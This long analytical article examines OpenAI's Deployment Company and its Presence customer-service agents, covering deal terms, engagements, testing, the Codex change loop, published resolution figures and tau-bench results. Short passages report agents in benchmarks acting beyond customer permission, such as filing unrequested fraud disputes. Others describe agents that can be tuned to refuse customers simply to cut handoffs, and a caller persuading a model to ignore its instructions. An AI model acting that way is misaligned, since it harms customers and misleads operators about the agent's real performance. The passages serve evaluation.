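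The most unusual term is OpenAI's guarantee of a return to the outside backers, which Quartz reports as 17.5% a year over five years. Axios describes this as a minimum and says the investors' profits are capped. If the guarantee covers the full $4 billion, the backers would be due almost $9 billion after five years with compounding, or $7.5 billion without it.

The guaranteed return makes the $4 billion weaker evidence of confidence in the business. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* (2026) argued that firms like TPG wouldn't invest so much unless the economics worked. But an investor with a guaranteed return mainly needs to believe that OpenAI can pay it. In that respect the deal is somewhat like a high-interest loan to OpenAI, which carries much of the risk that the engineering business does badly.

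### How an engagement works

A typical engagement begins with a diagnosis of where AI could create the most value for the customer. The engineers work with the customer's leadership and operating teams to pick a small number of workflows, then design, build, test and launch a system inside the organisation.

The diagnosis is the main difference from buying an agent for a known job, because the customer doesn't have to know in advance what it wants. It could also help with the problem Gartner's Anushree Verma described, that companies often apply agents to the wrong work. But a firm that makes money by installing AI has a reason to find places for it, and OpenAI hasn't said how often a diagnosis ends with advice not to build anything.

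OpenAI's work for John Deere, the farm machinery maker, partly illustrates the building and testing. According to OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises*, the aim was to give farmers AI-powered recommendations during the planting season. The team reviewed hundreds of real examples with experts in the field, built its own evaluation system to measure accuracy, and then improved the model's performance in quick rounds. Most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study lacked evaluation at this level. OpenAI reports that farmers cut their chemical use by up to 70%, but that is the best case, and the typical reduction could be much smaller.

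OpenAI describes these systems as bespoke, and they are slow to build. Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's internal FDE programme, said teams usually have one to five engineers and projects last from several months to several years, according to Wallstreetcn's *Full Push for Enterprise AI Deployment!* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report of 31 July. With teams of that size, 150 engineers could serve between 30 and 150 customers at a time. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so demand from those businesses alone could be many times what it can handle.

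OpenAI can get around this limit by turning repeated work into products. It says its engineers look for patterns that recur across customers and build them into its tools, such as the Agents SDK. An agent that answers billing questions is a good candidate, since many companies need one. Presence fits this approach well, though OpenAI hasn't said it developed from any particular engagement.

### Tomoro, Northslope and borrowed engineers

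The Deployment Company planned to get its first engineers mostly by buying firms that already employed them. At launch, OpenAI had agreed to acquire Tomoro, a London consultancy founded in 2023 whose clients included Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. The deal was to bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The Next Web reported that Tomoro had been OpenAI's unofficial deployment arm in Britain and the rest of Europe, so many of its staff presumably knew OpenAI's products already.

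On 8 July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, an applied AI firm whose founders came from Palantir, the data analysis company that popularized the FDE model. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that the deal would bring the Deployment Company's total to "hundreds" of engineers. Dina's *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (2026) says Northslope alone would add hundreds, but Dina relies on Axios and probably mistook the total for the increase. OpenAI also planned to lend the Deployment Company some of its own FDEs.

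OpenAI had agreed to both acquisitions, but they still needed regulatory approval. OpenAI expected the Tomoro deal to close within months of May, while The Next Web expected it to close in the second half of the year. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that either deal has closed, though several news outlets, including Wallstreetcn in July, wrote about Tomoro as if the purchase were complete. Without the two acquired teams, the Deployment Company would be smaller and would depend heavily on engineers borrowed from OpenAI and on its own hires.

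OpenAI hasn't published a headcount more exact than "hundreds". The Next Web cited unnamed analysts who expected 2,000 to 4,000 deployment engineers within three years, which would require very fast hiring or many more acquisitions. *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Ode, Anthropic's similar venture with private equity firms, had about 160 senior engineers in August.

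Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, previously spent four years leading an FDE team at OpenAI that grew to more than 100 people. At the end of July, nearly three months after the launch, the company was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour those with long relationships with OpenAI. OpenAI hasn't published a result from any project it credits to the Deployment Company rather than to its own earlier FDE work, so the best evidence for the method comes from before the company existed or from its first months.

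### The credit-risk tool at BBVA

The most concrete of these results concerns a tool for analysing credit risk, the risk that a borrower won't repay. Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation, told the Wall Street Journal that his team had worked on the tool for several months before an OpenAI engineer joined. The engineer showed them a different design which, among other changes, added agents that evaluate and audit other agents' output. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of the Journal's report.

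The summary doesn't define "accuracy". It could mean the share of figures that the tool extracts correctly from a company's accounts, or how often its assessment agrees with a human analyst's. It probably doesn't mean how often the tool correctly predicts whether a borrower will default. Most borrowers repay, so a tool that predicted repayment every time would usually score well above 60%.

On any of these definitions, an 80% score means that one result in five is wrong. That might be useful in a draft that an analyst checks, but unacceptable in a system that approves loans without review. The auditing agents could help if they flag doubtful cases for a person, but they would help less if they ran on the same model as the agents they check, since they might then miss some of the same errors. López's account doesn't include how often the auditors miss an error or how much time analysts now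 spend checking.

It's also hard to say how much of the gain came from the engineer. BBVA's team had been improving the tool already and might have got further alone. A newer model could have contributed too. But the error rate roughly halved after a single engineer joined, and López credited specific advice on design, which makes it plausible that the engineer's knowledge mattered. (BBVA also has an older credit tool, a custom GPT called Credit Analysis Pro, which gathers information for analysts. It's a separate project.)

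The case supports only the conclusion that an OpenAI engineer probably helped one customer with a difficult system. That customer, BBVA, was already working closely with OpenAI, and it had a financial interest in the Deployment Company by the time López spoke.

### Investors who are also customers and installers

BBVA was already an OpenAI customer when it became a founding partner of the Deployment Company in May. At the end of 2025, it signed a strategic partnership with OpenAI, which agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 BBVA employees, ten times as many as before. *BBVA's Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), published by BBVA's lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, confirms that the founding partnership involved an investment. OpenAI also names BBVA and SoftBank as early users of Presence.

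There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Engineers need access to sensitive systems, and a customer that owns part of the business has more reason to give them that access and tolerate early failures. BBVA worked with OpenAI before investing, which also counts in OpenAI's favour, because a bank unhappy with the work would be less likely to invest. That inference is weaker if the guaranteed return applies to BBVA. The bank wasn't among the five investors Quartz named as the source of the $4 billion, so its terms could be different.

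The same companies provide the money, the first projects and the testimonials, which creates a potential conflict of interest. If BBVA praises a system built by OpenAI's engineers, it may well be sincere, but the praise also helps a business in which the bank holds a stake. A company without a stake can learn more from BBVA's measurements, where they are clear, than from its praise.

The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) described the plan as turning companies owned by private equity firms into a captive sales channel. OpenAI says its investors have long experience of changing how their companies operate, and that a system that works at one of these companies can be adapted for others. Both accounts could be true, but if an owner encourages its companies to hire the Deployment Company, growth in customer numbers will reflect the owner's influence as well as the quality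 of the work.

All three consulting firms that invested also help install OpenAI's products. McKinsey and Capgemini joined the Frontier alliances in February. Bain & Company is part of a newer partner network that also includes Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Accenture. OpenAI is investing $150 million in that network. IBM made a similar agreement in August, and *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that it brings OpenAI-trained FDEs into IBM's consulting work.

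Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner argued that AI companies lack direct access to boards and senior executives and can't advise them in depth on transforming a business. OpenAI replied that it talks to boards often. Even so, BCG's Vikas Taneja was probably right that consultants are better placed than one to five engineers to handle wider changes in an organisation, such as new roles for staff.

The consultancies' motives for investing are less clear. Axios offered a generous reading, that they will learn about OpenAI's plans and can pass this on to clients, and a cynical one, that they are paying for a business that will replace them. The conflict of interest matters more to clients. A consultant recommending an AI supplier should weigh OpenAI against its competitors, but McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain now gain if the Deployment Company does well. The cap on profits limits this incentive somewhat,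 and the consultancies also have deals with OpenAI's rivals. A client would still be sensible to ask for a comparison with at least one other supplier before accepting the recommendation.

The Deployment Company's engineers offer no such choice. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* said there was no chance they would use an Anthropic model, even a better one, and expected executives to worry about lock-in, where changing supplier becomes too costly. OpenAI counters that its engineers know where its models are heading and can build systems that improve as new ones come out. That is an advantage for a customer that has already settled on OpenAI, but less of one for a customer that wants to be able to switch, particularly since the leading models have been overtaking each other within months.

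Parekh reports a harsher objection from Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, who has been warning executives that AI companies absorb their customers' data and know-how and will eventually compete with them. Palantir sells a competing service, so Karp has a commercial interest in saying this. But OpenAI openly reuses what its engineers learn, and The Decoder saw access to customers' workflows as an advantage that AI labs can't recreate on their own. Reusing a general method, such as having one agent audit another, doesn't require keeping a bank's records. It is harder to separate a general method from a company's own know-how, and a customer should settle that boundary in the contract before the engineers arrive.

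### Whose engineers a customer gets

OpenAI now offers Frontier customers engineers from the Deployment Company, but it still has its own forward-deployed engineers too. In July, Jarvis was still running the internal programme, and some of its members were due to join the Deployment Company on loan.

OpenAI hasn't published a rule for dividing work between itself and the Deployment Company. It calls the Deployment Company both a standalone business unit and an extension of OpenAI, and promises customers a unified experience whether they work with either or both. The July announcement of Presence mentions OpenAI's engineers and selected systems integrators, but not the Deployment Company. The Deployment Company might still supply some of those engineers, since the two teams lend each other staff, but Presence customers can't assume it will.

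The distinction may hardly matter in day-to-day work, since the engineers use the same models and some have worked for both organisations. It matters more for the contract, because a customer needs to know which company employs the engineers, who can see its data and who has to fix the system if it fails after the engineers leave.

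## July 2026: Presence, how an agent is set up, tested and changed

Presence, which OpenAI launched on 22 July 2026, gives a voice or chat agent only the knowledge and system access its job requires. The company using the agent decides what it may do alone, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

OpenAI's product page lists six kinds of work, starting with customer support. In insurance claims, an agent collects the required information, applies the claims policy, updates the insurer's systems and sends complex or risky cases to specialists. A human resources agent answers questions about leave and payroll, and helps new hires with their forms and equipment. On an IT help desk, an agent resets passwords and manages account access. In procurement, an agent takes new suppliers and purchase orders from request to approval.

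The sixth job is sales, and OpenAI describes it inconsistently. In the launch post, it mentions outbound sales, in which the seller makes the first contact. But on the product page, it describes an agent that responds to people who have already shown interest, finds out what they want and updates their records for the sales team. A company that wants an agent to call people unprompted would need to ask whether Presence covers that.

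All six jobs involve many similar requests and follow rules that somebody can write down. They differ more in how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong refund may cost a company $30, but resetting a password for an impostor could let an attacker into its systems.

### A disputed bill, from first words to close

OpenAI's launch post outlines, in order, the steps an agent would take to resolve a billing issue, but it gives few details, so the amounts and rules in the following example are hypothetical. The phone company's customer has a bill that shows the same $30 charge twice. The charge is below the agent's $50 limit.

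The customer says she has been charged twice and is thinking of leaving. The model has to recognise that this is mainly a billing complaint, then follow the right standard operating procedure (SOP), the company's written instructions for one kind of request. If it picks the cancellation procedure instead, the result could be wrong even if every later step goes smoothly. OpenAI says in its help article that Presence can combine a model that handles live conversation with deeper reasoning. This matters on the phone, where a few seconds of silence can make a caller think the line has dropped.

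The agent then verifies who she is, perhaps with a code sent to the number on the account. OpenAI and the customer company agree on the method for each deployment. A guardrail can stop the agent from reading out account details before she passes the check. Having the connected software withhold account data until then is safer still, because a persuasive caller can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions.

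Next, the agent looks up her bill through a connection to the billing system, where its permissions cover only her account. It finds two charges of $30 on the same day.

The agent now has to apply the company's policy. Two identical charges aren't always a mistake, since a household might have two phone lines on the same plan. The policy needs to define a duplicate, for example as two charges for the same service, line and billing period. Here both charges are for one line, so the customer is owed a refund.

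The refund is an approved action, which means the company has decided the agent may do it. The company could give the agent a tool that refunds one charge of up to $50 on a verified account, without giving it general permission to edit bills. The agent issues the $30 refund and tells the customer when to expect it.

If the charge were $80, the agent would need a supervisor to approve the refund or would have to hand over the call. The agent stays in the conversation while the supervisor decides. That could work well in chat, but a phone caller won't wait long for a busy supervisor, so a handoff may be more practical. The employee who takes the call should be able to see that the customer has passed the identity check, which charges she disputes and why the agent stopped.

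Guardrails apply throughout the call and can also restrict which sources an agent uses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that limits which product databases an agent can use to answer sales questions.

After the call, the company has a record of the conversation and of every action the agent took. Presence also shows what customers are contacting the company about. SiliconANGLE suggests a software company could use this to find its users' most common technical problems. If hundreds of callers report double charges in the same week, the phone company should repair its billing system rather than just improve its refund agent.

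The same customer might have used chat instead. OpenAI lets companies keep policies, tests and escalation rules the same across channels and change only what needs to differ. The $50 limit should probably be the same in both, but a customer who has already signed in to the company's website may not need another identity check.

### The six steps of installation

OpenAI's engineers, a partner firm or both install Presence with the customer. The help article describes six steps, starting with the business outcomes, success criteria and first workflows. For billing disputes, a sensible criterion would be that the customer gets the right amount and doesn't have to call again. A company that measured only how many calls its staff avoided could end up with an agent that gets rid of callers without helping them. It's also better to agree on the criteria before anyone has seen results, so that nobody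 can pick the most flattering measure.

In the second step, the engineers connect the company's systems and turn its policies, permissions and escalation paths into a form the agent can use. The company may have to settle questions that its staff have been answering case by case. An instruction such as "Refund obvious billing errors promptly" may be clear enough to an experienced employee, but an agent needs rules for what counts as an error, how much it can refund and which cases to leave alone.

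The third step is a security, privacy and legal review. In August, Kobsik (2026) noted in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses* that OpenAI hadn't explained how it handles requirements such as those of the EU AI Act. A company with customers in Europe would therefore need to get answers during this review, before it spends much on testing.

Testing, the fourth step, includes acceptance tests, in which the customer checks that the agent meets the agreed criteria. According to SiliconANGLE, Presence can generate requests that the agent would rarely meet in real use and measure how well it responds. The graders check the outcome and whether the agent followed policy, used its tools correctly and escalated when it should have.

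OpenAI hasn't published how these graders work inside, but its account of Parloa, another maker of customer service agents, shows a common design in which Parloa tests its agents with both fixed checks and judgements by a language model. In the billing example, a fixed check could confirm that the refund was exactly $30 and that the identity check came first. A model would be more useful for judging whether the agent explained the policy accurately, since there are many acceptable explanations. The model can also judge wrongly, so staff should read a sample of the conversations it passed as well as those it failed.

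The fifth step is a gradual launch with monitoring. In the sixth, the team reviews what happened and makes tested improvements, and this work continues for as long as the agent runs. OpenAI doesn't say how long it typically takes to get from the first step to launch, or how its engineers and the customer's staff divide the work.

OpenAI warns that ingesting a company's documents doesn't make an agent ready for production. The documents may contradict each other, for example if an old refund policy is still on the company's internal website. They often leave out exceptions that supervisors allow. Even a complete and consistent set of documents wouldn't connect the agent to the billing system or set a limit on its refunds, and the company would still need to test whether the agent follows them.

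OpenAI's own support team went through a similar progression before Presence existed. OpenAI (2025) described a system that began by answering questions and later handled tasks such as refunds, invoices and incident lookups. The team could replay an agent's run step by step and inspect each tool call to find out what went wrong. It also used classifiers (models that sort or label text) to check tone, correctness and compliance with policy. The system has a lot in common with Presence, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of it was reused.

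### How a changed refund policy reaches the agent

After launch, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposes changes to a Presence agent through a Presence plugin, and people approve them. The agent doesn't rewrite its own instructions. One of OpenAI's launch screenshots shows test results for a new annual refund policy, but it doesn't give enough detail to follow the whole process, so this section uses a hypothetical software company to illustrate the rest.

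The company sells an annual plan for $120. Until the end of August, customers can get a full refund within 14 days and nothing after that. From 1 September, they can cancel at any time and get a refund for the unused months, so someone who cancels after four months receives $80. Because the company knows about this change in advance, it can update the agent's instructions and test them in August, without waiting for real customers to reveal a problem.

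Even so, nobody specified whether the new policy applies to customers who bought the plan before 1 September. The agent has no rule for them, so it correctly passes their requests to staff, and handoffs about annual refunds rise.

Codex examines the sessions, the handoffs and other quality signals, and finds that most of the extra handoffs involve earlier buyers. It can suggest an update that covers them, but it can't tell from the conversations which rule the company wants, because some employees may have paid these customers and others may have refused. If Codex copied the most common decision, it would turn a habit into company policy. A manager has to choose, and in this case decides that the new terms apply to everyone.

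The team then tests the proposed version against the live one by running both through the same staged conversations. Suppose the live version handles 170 of 200 conversations correctly and the proposed version handles 188. The proposed version might still fail five conversations that the live version passed, because it has started offering partial refunds to monthly subscribers, who aren't entitled to them. The totals alone wouldn't reveal this mistake, so the team should look separately at every conversation that went from a pass to a fail, correct the instructions and run the tests again.

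Once the team approves the change, it can release the new version to a small share of customers first. This limits the damage from a mistake, but staff may also take longer to notice it. If the company handles 100,000 conversations a month and 2,000 of them concern annual refunds, a release to 5% of customers would cover about 100 of those 2,000. An agent that mishandles one in 50 would make about two mistakes that month, and staff could easily miss both. For a change this narrow, the company would learn more by having employees check every annual refund the new version handles than by watching its overall success rate.

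If the new version is worse, the team can roll it back. In this example, the previous version is a safe choice because it passes earlier buyers to staff. Returning to the August version would be unsafe, even if it worked perfectly at the time, because it would refuse refunds the company now owes. A company therefore needs to know which older versions still match its current policies. Rolling back also doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, so the team would need the record of the agent's actions to find the affected customers.

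The loop works best for problems that show up in the records. A handoff usually shows that the agent recognised a limit or that the customer asked for a person. But if the agent confidently tells a customer that the old 14-day rule applies, she may believe it and hang up without a handoff, and the conversation could look like a success. In its launch post, OpenAI mentions quality signals besides handoffs but doesn't define them. A company would probably still need people to check some of the conversations that ended without a handoff. OpenAI's support staff did something like this in 2025, when they flagged good and bad examples, which then became tests.

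Fewer handoffs can also be a misleading goal. The software company could eliminate the extra handoffs by telling its agent to refuse every earlier buyer. Codex's suggested changes need a check on whether customers got the right result. Otherwise, the process could favour changes that only keep people away from staff.

Human approval only helps if the people who approve the changes have time to understand them. A team can fairly easily review one refund rule a month. If Codex proposed 30 changes a week, a busy team might start to accept whatever passed the tests, and the agent's behavior would then depend largely on how good the tests were. OpenAI hasn't said how many proposals a typical deployment produces.

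### Who can buy Presence, and what the contract has to settle

OpenAI decides access case by case. The workflow must be a repeatable, high-scale process that needs strong governance and reliability. OpenAI publishes no minimum volume, but a company with a few dozen billing disputes a month would probably be a poor candidate because the installation work would cost a lot per call.

The customer also has to be ready. OpenAI doesn't define readiness, but the installation steps suggest that a company needs systems the agent can connect to, policies clear enough to test, staff who can review changes, and clear authority for approving rules, such as those on refunds.

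The remaining condition is whether engineers are available to do the work, which the customer can't do much about. Even a company with a suitable workflow and well-organised systems may have to wait. OpenAI says it will keep supporting companies that build their own voice agents through its API.

OpenAI has published no price for Presence. It negotiates one for each deployment, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI Presence targets stickier revenues as AI firms release lower-cost models*, which cites The Register. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Presence Brings Governance to Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) noted the day after launch that many other commercial terms were also missing. EMARKETER advises customers to ask for the cost per resolved issue, not just the number of tokens used. That's good advice, provided the contract defines "resolved" and the cost includes the engineers. A low price per conversation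 could be poor value if every policy change requires another paid project.

The choice of models is also specific to each deployment. Presence runs on OpenAI's models, but the launch announcement didn't name one, as Fagan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Presence Pitches 'Trusted' AI Agents to Enterprises*. According to the help article, the configuration can change as the workflow develops. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break instructions written for an old one, so a customer should agree with OpenAI on who can approve a switch. It would also be sensible to put a new model through the same tests as a new refund policy.

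OpenAI and the customer also have to agree on what data the agent can access, what the system logs, how it masks sensitive details, where and for how long it stores records, and who can see them. The billing agent's logs might contain recorded calls and payment details, so a company can't tell from a general description of Presence whether its customers' data is safe. OpenAI also says it uses "generalized insights" from every deployment in its research and to improve the product for other customers, so Presence customers, like the Deployment Company's customers, have reason to settle in the contract what OpenAI may reuse.

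Service commitments also vary. If a voice agent stops working at a busy time, thousands of callers may need a person. A contract should therefore cover how quickly OpenAI or its partner must respond, and the company using the agent needs a plan for routing calls in the meantime.

EMARKETER expects the custom tests built for each customer to make Presence hard to leave. This seems likely, because the tests come to contain much of what the customer has learned about its difficult cases. A customer could reduce the problem by securing the right to export its procedures, staged conversations and grading rules. It would still have to rebuild the connections and test another supplier's agent, but it wouldn't have to rediscover every difficult case.

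### Access and channels since the launch

The terms of access hadn't changed by September, according to OpenAI's *Presence for enterprise*. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a self-serve version, a public price or any channel beyond voice and chat.

OpenAI's Presence pages also don't list the systems integrators that help install the product. PwC and IBM help companies install OpenAI's technology, but a company would need to check with OpenAI whether either can supply Presence.

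Presence could be confused with Business Agents, a newer product with a similar purpose. OpenAI released Business Agents in beta on 10 November as part of a service that lets companies manage their ChatGPT profiles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, reports that eligible US online shops and service firms can use these agents to answer customers' questions with the company's product details. People reach the agents through a company's ChatGPT profile, and companies can pay to promote them as ads. For now, customers have to make purchases on the company's own website. Business Agents are separate from Presence, and their release didn't open Presence to smaller companies.

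## What the first results of Presence show

The only results OpenAI has published for Presence come from its own English-language phone support line. The agent there takes open-ended requests, verifies callers, uses their account details and carries out approved actions. In the July launch post, OpenAI reported that the agent resolves 75% of inbound issues without human help and that, within weeks, it had met or exceeded the benchmarks OpenAI uses to grade frontline human support. OpenAI also said the improvement loop, in which Codex proposes changes for people to approve, had cut handoffs by 15 percentage points in 10 days, with help from its launch team.

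Some news reports changed what these figures mean. SiliconANGLE wrote that Presence "processes about 75%" of OpenAI's support requests, but an agent can process a request by taking down the details and passing the caller to a person. It also wrote that Presence matched the response quality of OpenAI's support staff. OpenAI claimed only that Presence reached the benchmarks used to grade those staff, which could be lower than what a typical employee achieves.

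CXM's *OpenAI's Landmark New AI Agent Platform, Presence, Bets On Guardrails and Compliance* reported 75% of issues as 75% of calls, although one customer may call three times about a single issue. It also said handoffs fell in the "first ten days", but OpenAI didn't say which ten days it meant. 钟 (2026) reported in *OpenAI亲自下场搅动千亿AI客服市场*, on the Chinese site IT168, that quality had exceeded the benchmarks, omitting the possibility that it only met them, and described the 15-point fall in handoffs as a further gain on top of the 75%.

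### The arithmetic on 10,000 issues

If the line receives 10,000 issues, a 75% resolution rate means the agent closes 7,500 and hands off 2,500, assuming that every unresolved issue goes to a person. If the 15-point fall ended at that level, the handoff rate dropped from 40% to 25%. Ten days of changes would then have cut handoffs by 37.5%, from 4,000 to 2,500, which would be a large reduction in the staff's work.

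But OpenAI doesn't say whether the 75% was measured when the 15-point fall ended. For example, the handoff rate might have dropped from 60% to 45% soon after the agent went live, and later changes might have brought it down to 25%. In that case, handoffs fell by a quarter over the ten days, from 6,000 to 4,500. If the fall came after the agent had reached 75%, as 钟 assumed, the handoff rate would now be 10% and the agent would be resolving about 90% of issues. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI would presumably have advertised the 90%.

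It's also unclear how much of the fall came from the improvement loop. OpenAI hasn't published the line's call volume. If it compared two days with 40 calls each, a drop from 16 handoffs to 10 could easily be chance, but the same percentage drop would be very unlikely to be chance if the line took 4,000 calls a day. Even with many calls, the mix of cases might have changed, for instance because engineers fixed a login fault that had been sending difficult cases to the line.

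Another company might not improve as fast, because OpenAI's launch team was working on OpenAI's own support line and had easy access to the people who run its billing and account systems. Early gains are also often the easiest, since adding one missing procedure can remove a group of handoffs.

### What could count as resolved

OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "resolved", and the 75% could mean quite different things depending on the definition.

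Suppose a caller has lost access to her account. The agent asks her to spell her email address, mishears it twice and can't verify her, so she hangs up without reaching an employee. If "resolved" means only that the call ended without a handoff, her call counts as resolved, and so does a second call if she tries again the next day and gives up. Of the 7,500 issues in the example, 1,000 might come from callers who gave up and another 500 from people who had to contact OpenAI again about the same problem. The agent would then have solved 6,000 issues, or 60% of the total.

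The resolution rate also depends on which calls OpenAI counts. If 10,000 calls came in and OpenAI excluded 1,000 abandoned ones, the agent could resolve 6,750 of the remaining 9,000 and score 75%, even though it resolved only 67.5% of all calls.

A stricter definition would count an issue as resolved only if the customer got the right outcome and didn't have to come back about it within a set period, such as a week. OpenAI may well use a similar definition, since "resolves" suggests more than "ends". But it hasn't published its definition or a figure for repeat calls, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

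Wrong actions, such as cancelling the wrong subscription, can also be counted as resolutions. OpenAI hasn't published an error rate, but a rate of 1% among 7,500 resolved issues would affect 75 customers.

The mix of issues matters most to a company wondering whether it could get the same result. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 issues are simple, such as changing a payment card, and the agent resolves 90% of them. It would then need to resolve only 15% of the 2,000 difficult issues to reach 75% overall. At a company whose issues are half simple and half difficult, the same agent would resolve 52.5%.

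OpenAI's quality benchmarks are hard to interpret for similar reasons. OpenAI hasn't published the criteria, the pass mark or its human staff's scores. It also doesn't say whether the grades cover every call or only those the agent handled without passing them to a person. If the agent passed on the hardest calls and the grades cover only the rest, the agent was graded on easier calls than the staff were.

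Presence customers may also be hard to compare with each other. OpenAI sets success criteria separately with each one, so a bank and an insurer could both report 75% and mean different things by it.

The phone line still shows that a Presence agent can take calls from the public and complete some account tasks on a live service, which a demonstration wouldn't show. It's weak evidence of how often customers get the right result, and even weaker evidence of how Presence would perform at a bank.

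### BBVA, SoftBank and IAG

OpenAI calls Presence "battle-tested", but Fagan pointed out on launch day that every outside customer the company named was still testing it. BBVA was exploring voice support for everyday banking in Mexico. SoftBank was testing natural customer conversations in Japanese. IAG, an Australian insurer, was exploring support for customers during severe weather and other periods of high demand.

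Read generously, "battle-tested" refers to the methods and components, since OpenAI says it built Presence through years of deploying agents with customers. That experience is useful and may be why OpenAI's own phone line improved quickly. But it isn't the same as testing the finished product in several companies, and some press coverage didn't make the difference clear. For example, Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Presence for enterprise voice agents*, repeated the phone-line figures accurately but wrote that IAG "plans to use" the system, whereas OpenAI had written that IAG was exploring it.

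IAG has given the most detail. A spokesperson told iTnews, in *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response*, that the company was still designing its system and had not yet deployed it. IAG aimed to implement Presence between July and December 2026. It planned for AI agents to help customers lodge simple, non-disaster claims by phone so that claims staff could get to disaster victims sooner.

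Starting with simple claims seems sensible, because regulators are watching natural-disaster claims more closely than any other area, as Libatique (2026) noted in *IAG bets on agentic AI where conduct risk is highest*. But with simple claims first, IAG's first resolution rate, if it publishes one, may not show much about how an agent treats someone whose house has just flooded. A more useful figure would be how much sooner disaster victims reached a person.

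There is little sign of progress since then. On 1 September, S&P Global (2026) reported that IAG's chief executive, Nicholas Hawkins, still described faster claims handling as an expected benefit of the partnership. He also said staff had published more than 90 AI agents, but this referred to IAG's wider use of AI, so those agents aren't evidence that Presence is live.

BBVA's existing assistant, Blue, could also be mistaken for a Presence agent. *La IA toma el control de tus apps bancarias* (Fuentes, 2026) reported in October that Blue was speeding up customer service in Mexico, where BBVA is exploring Presence. Blue runs on OpenAI's models, but according to OpenAI, BBVA had already rolled it out when the two companies expanded their partnership at the end of 2025. Its use in Mexico doesn't show that BBVA has put a Presence agent into service.

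By early December, neither BBVA nor IAG appears to have announced a live Presence agent, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from any of the three companies or newer figures for its own line. This isn't strong evidence of trouble, since banks and insurers have good reason to move slowly and HP took almost five months to get beyond its Frontier pilots. But IAG's target period ends this month, so a longer silence would start to suggest a delay. Any success that BBVA or SoftBank reports would come from a company that holds a stake in the Deployment Company.

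### Tests that check whether the job was done

Outside researchers already test customer service agents in ways that avoid some of the problems with resolution rates. The best-known tests are the tau-bench family, which Sierra started in June 2024. Sierra competes with Presence, but the tests' tasks and code are public, so others can check them.

In a tau-bench task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent must talk with the customer, look up records, follow a written policy and make the right changes to a database. Software then compares the final database with what it should contain. An agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails, even if the simulated customer is satisfied. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers these tasks well suited to measuring reliability because rules such as refund policies and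 change fees are explicit, so violations can be identified.

The most recent results come from Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version released in October. They ran each task three times and averaged the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.7% of airline tasks, 83.0% of retail tasks and 90.9% of telecom tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better, with 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%.

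These results are partly relevant to SoftBank's tests. On airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.4% in Japanese and 95.1% in English. On comparable retail and telecom tasks, it did better in Japanese, slightly in retail and by about six points in telecom. So Japanese doesn't seem to be a general obstacle for this model. However, J-tau uses text and measures whether the agent finishes the task, while SoftBank also wants its conversations to sound natural.

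Yano and colleagues also found mistakes in the original test. About 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the simulated customer lacked the information needed to choose between several payment cards. The scoring also left out runs in which an agent kept giving empty or malformed responses. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on airline tasks without those runs and 28.7% when they counted as failures. The strongest models' scores changed little. Leaving abandoned calls out of a phone line's total would similarly inflate its resolution rate.

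### Succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent handles the same request consistently. Tau-bench measures this with Pass^k. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a test of voice agents, defines Pass^k as the probability that all k runs of a scenario succeed. Pass^1 is therefore the ordinary success rate, and Pass^4 is the probability that all four runs succeed.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and each run is independent. Its Pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Another agent might solve 80 of 100 tasks every time and fail the other 20 every time. Its average and its Pass^4 are both 80%. A company would usually prefer the consistent agent, because it could have its staff handle the 20 kinds of request that always fail. With the erratic agent, four customers with the same billing error might get three refunds and one refusal, and the company couldn't predict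 who would be refused.

Sierra's *τ-knowledge* has the repeated-attempts results most relevant to BBVA. It simulates customer support at a financial company, where the agent has to search 698 documents about products and internal procedures. A task requires information from 18.6 documents on average and takes about nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to notice that the policies on disputes and credit limits interact, complete the steps in the right order and later refuse a request that breaks the rules.

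OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best result in Sierra's latest published update, with a Pass^1 of 37.4% and a Pass^4 of 20.6%. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best scores were 25.5% and 9.3%. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so current scores are probably higher.

GPT-5.5's Pass^4 is 20.6%, but it would be only about 2% if the model had the same 37.4% chance on every task. Its successes are therefore concentrated in tasks it solves fairly reliably. This somewhat supports OpenAI's approach of giving each Presence agent one narrow job, as long as the company can identify in advance which jobs the model does reliably.

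Sierra also found that many models took the expected actions and then others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. This is a failure under the test's rules, but it would pass as a success on a phone line where handoffs were the only measure.

### How much harder is a phone call?

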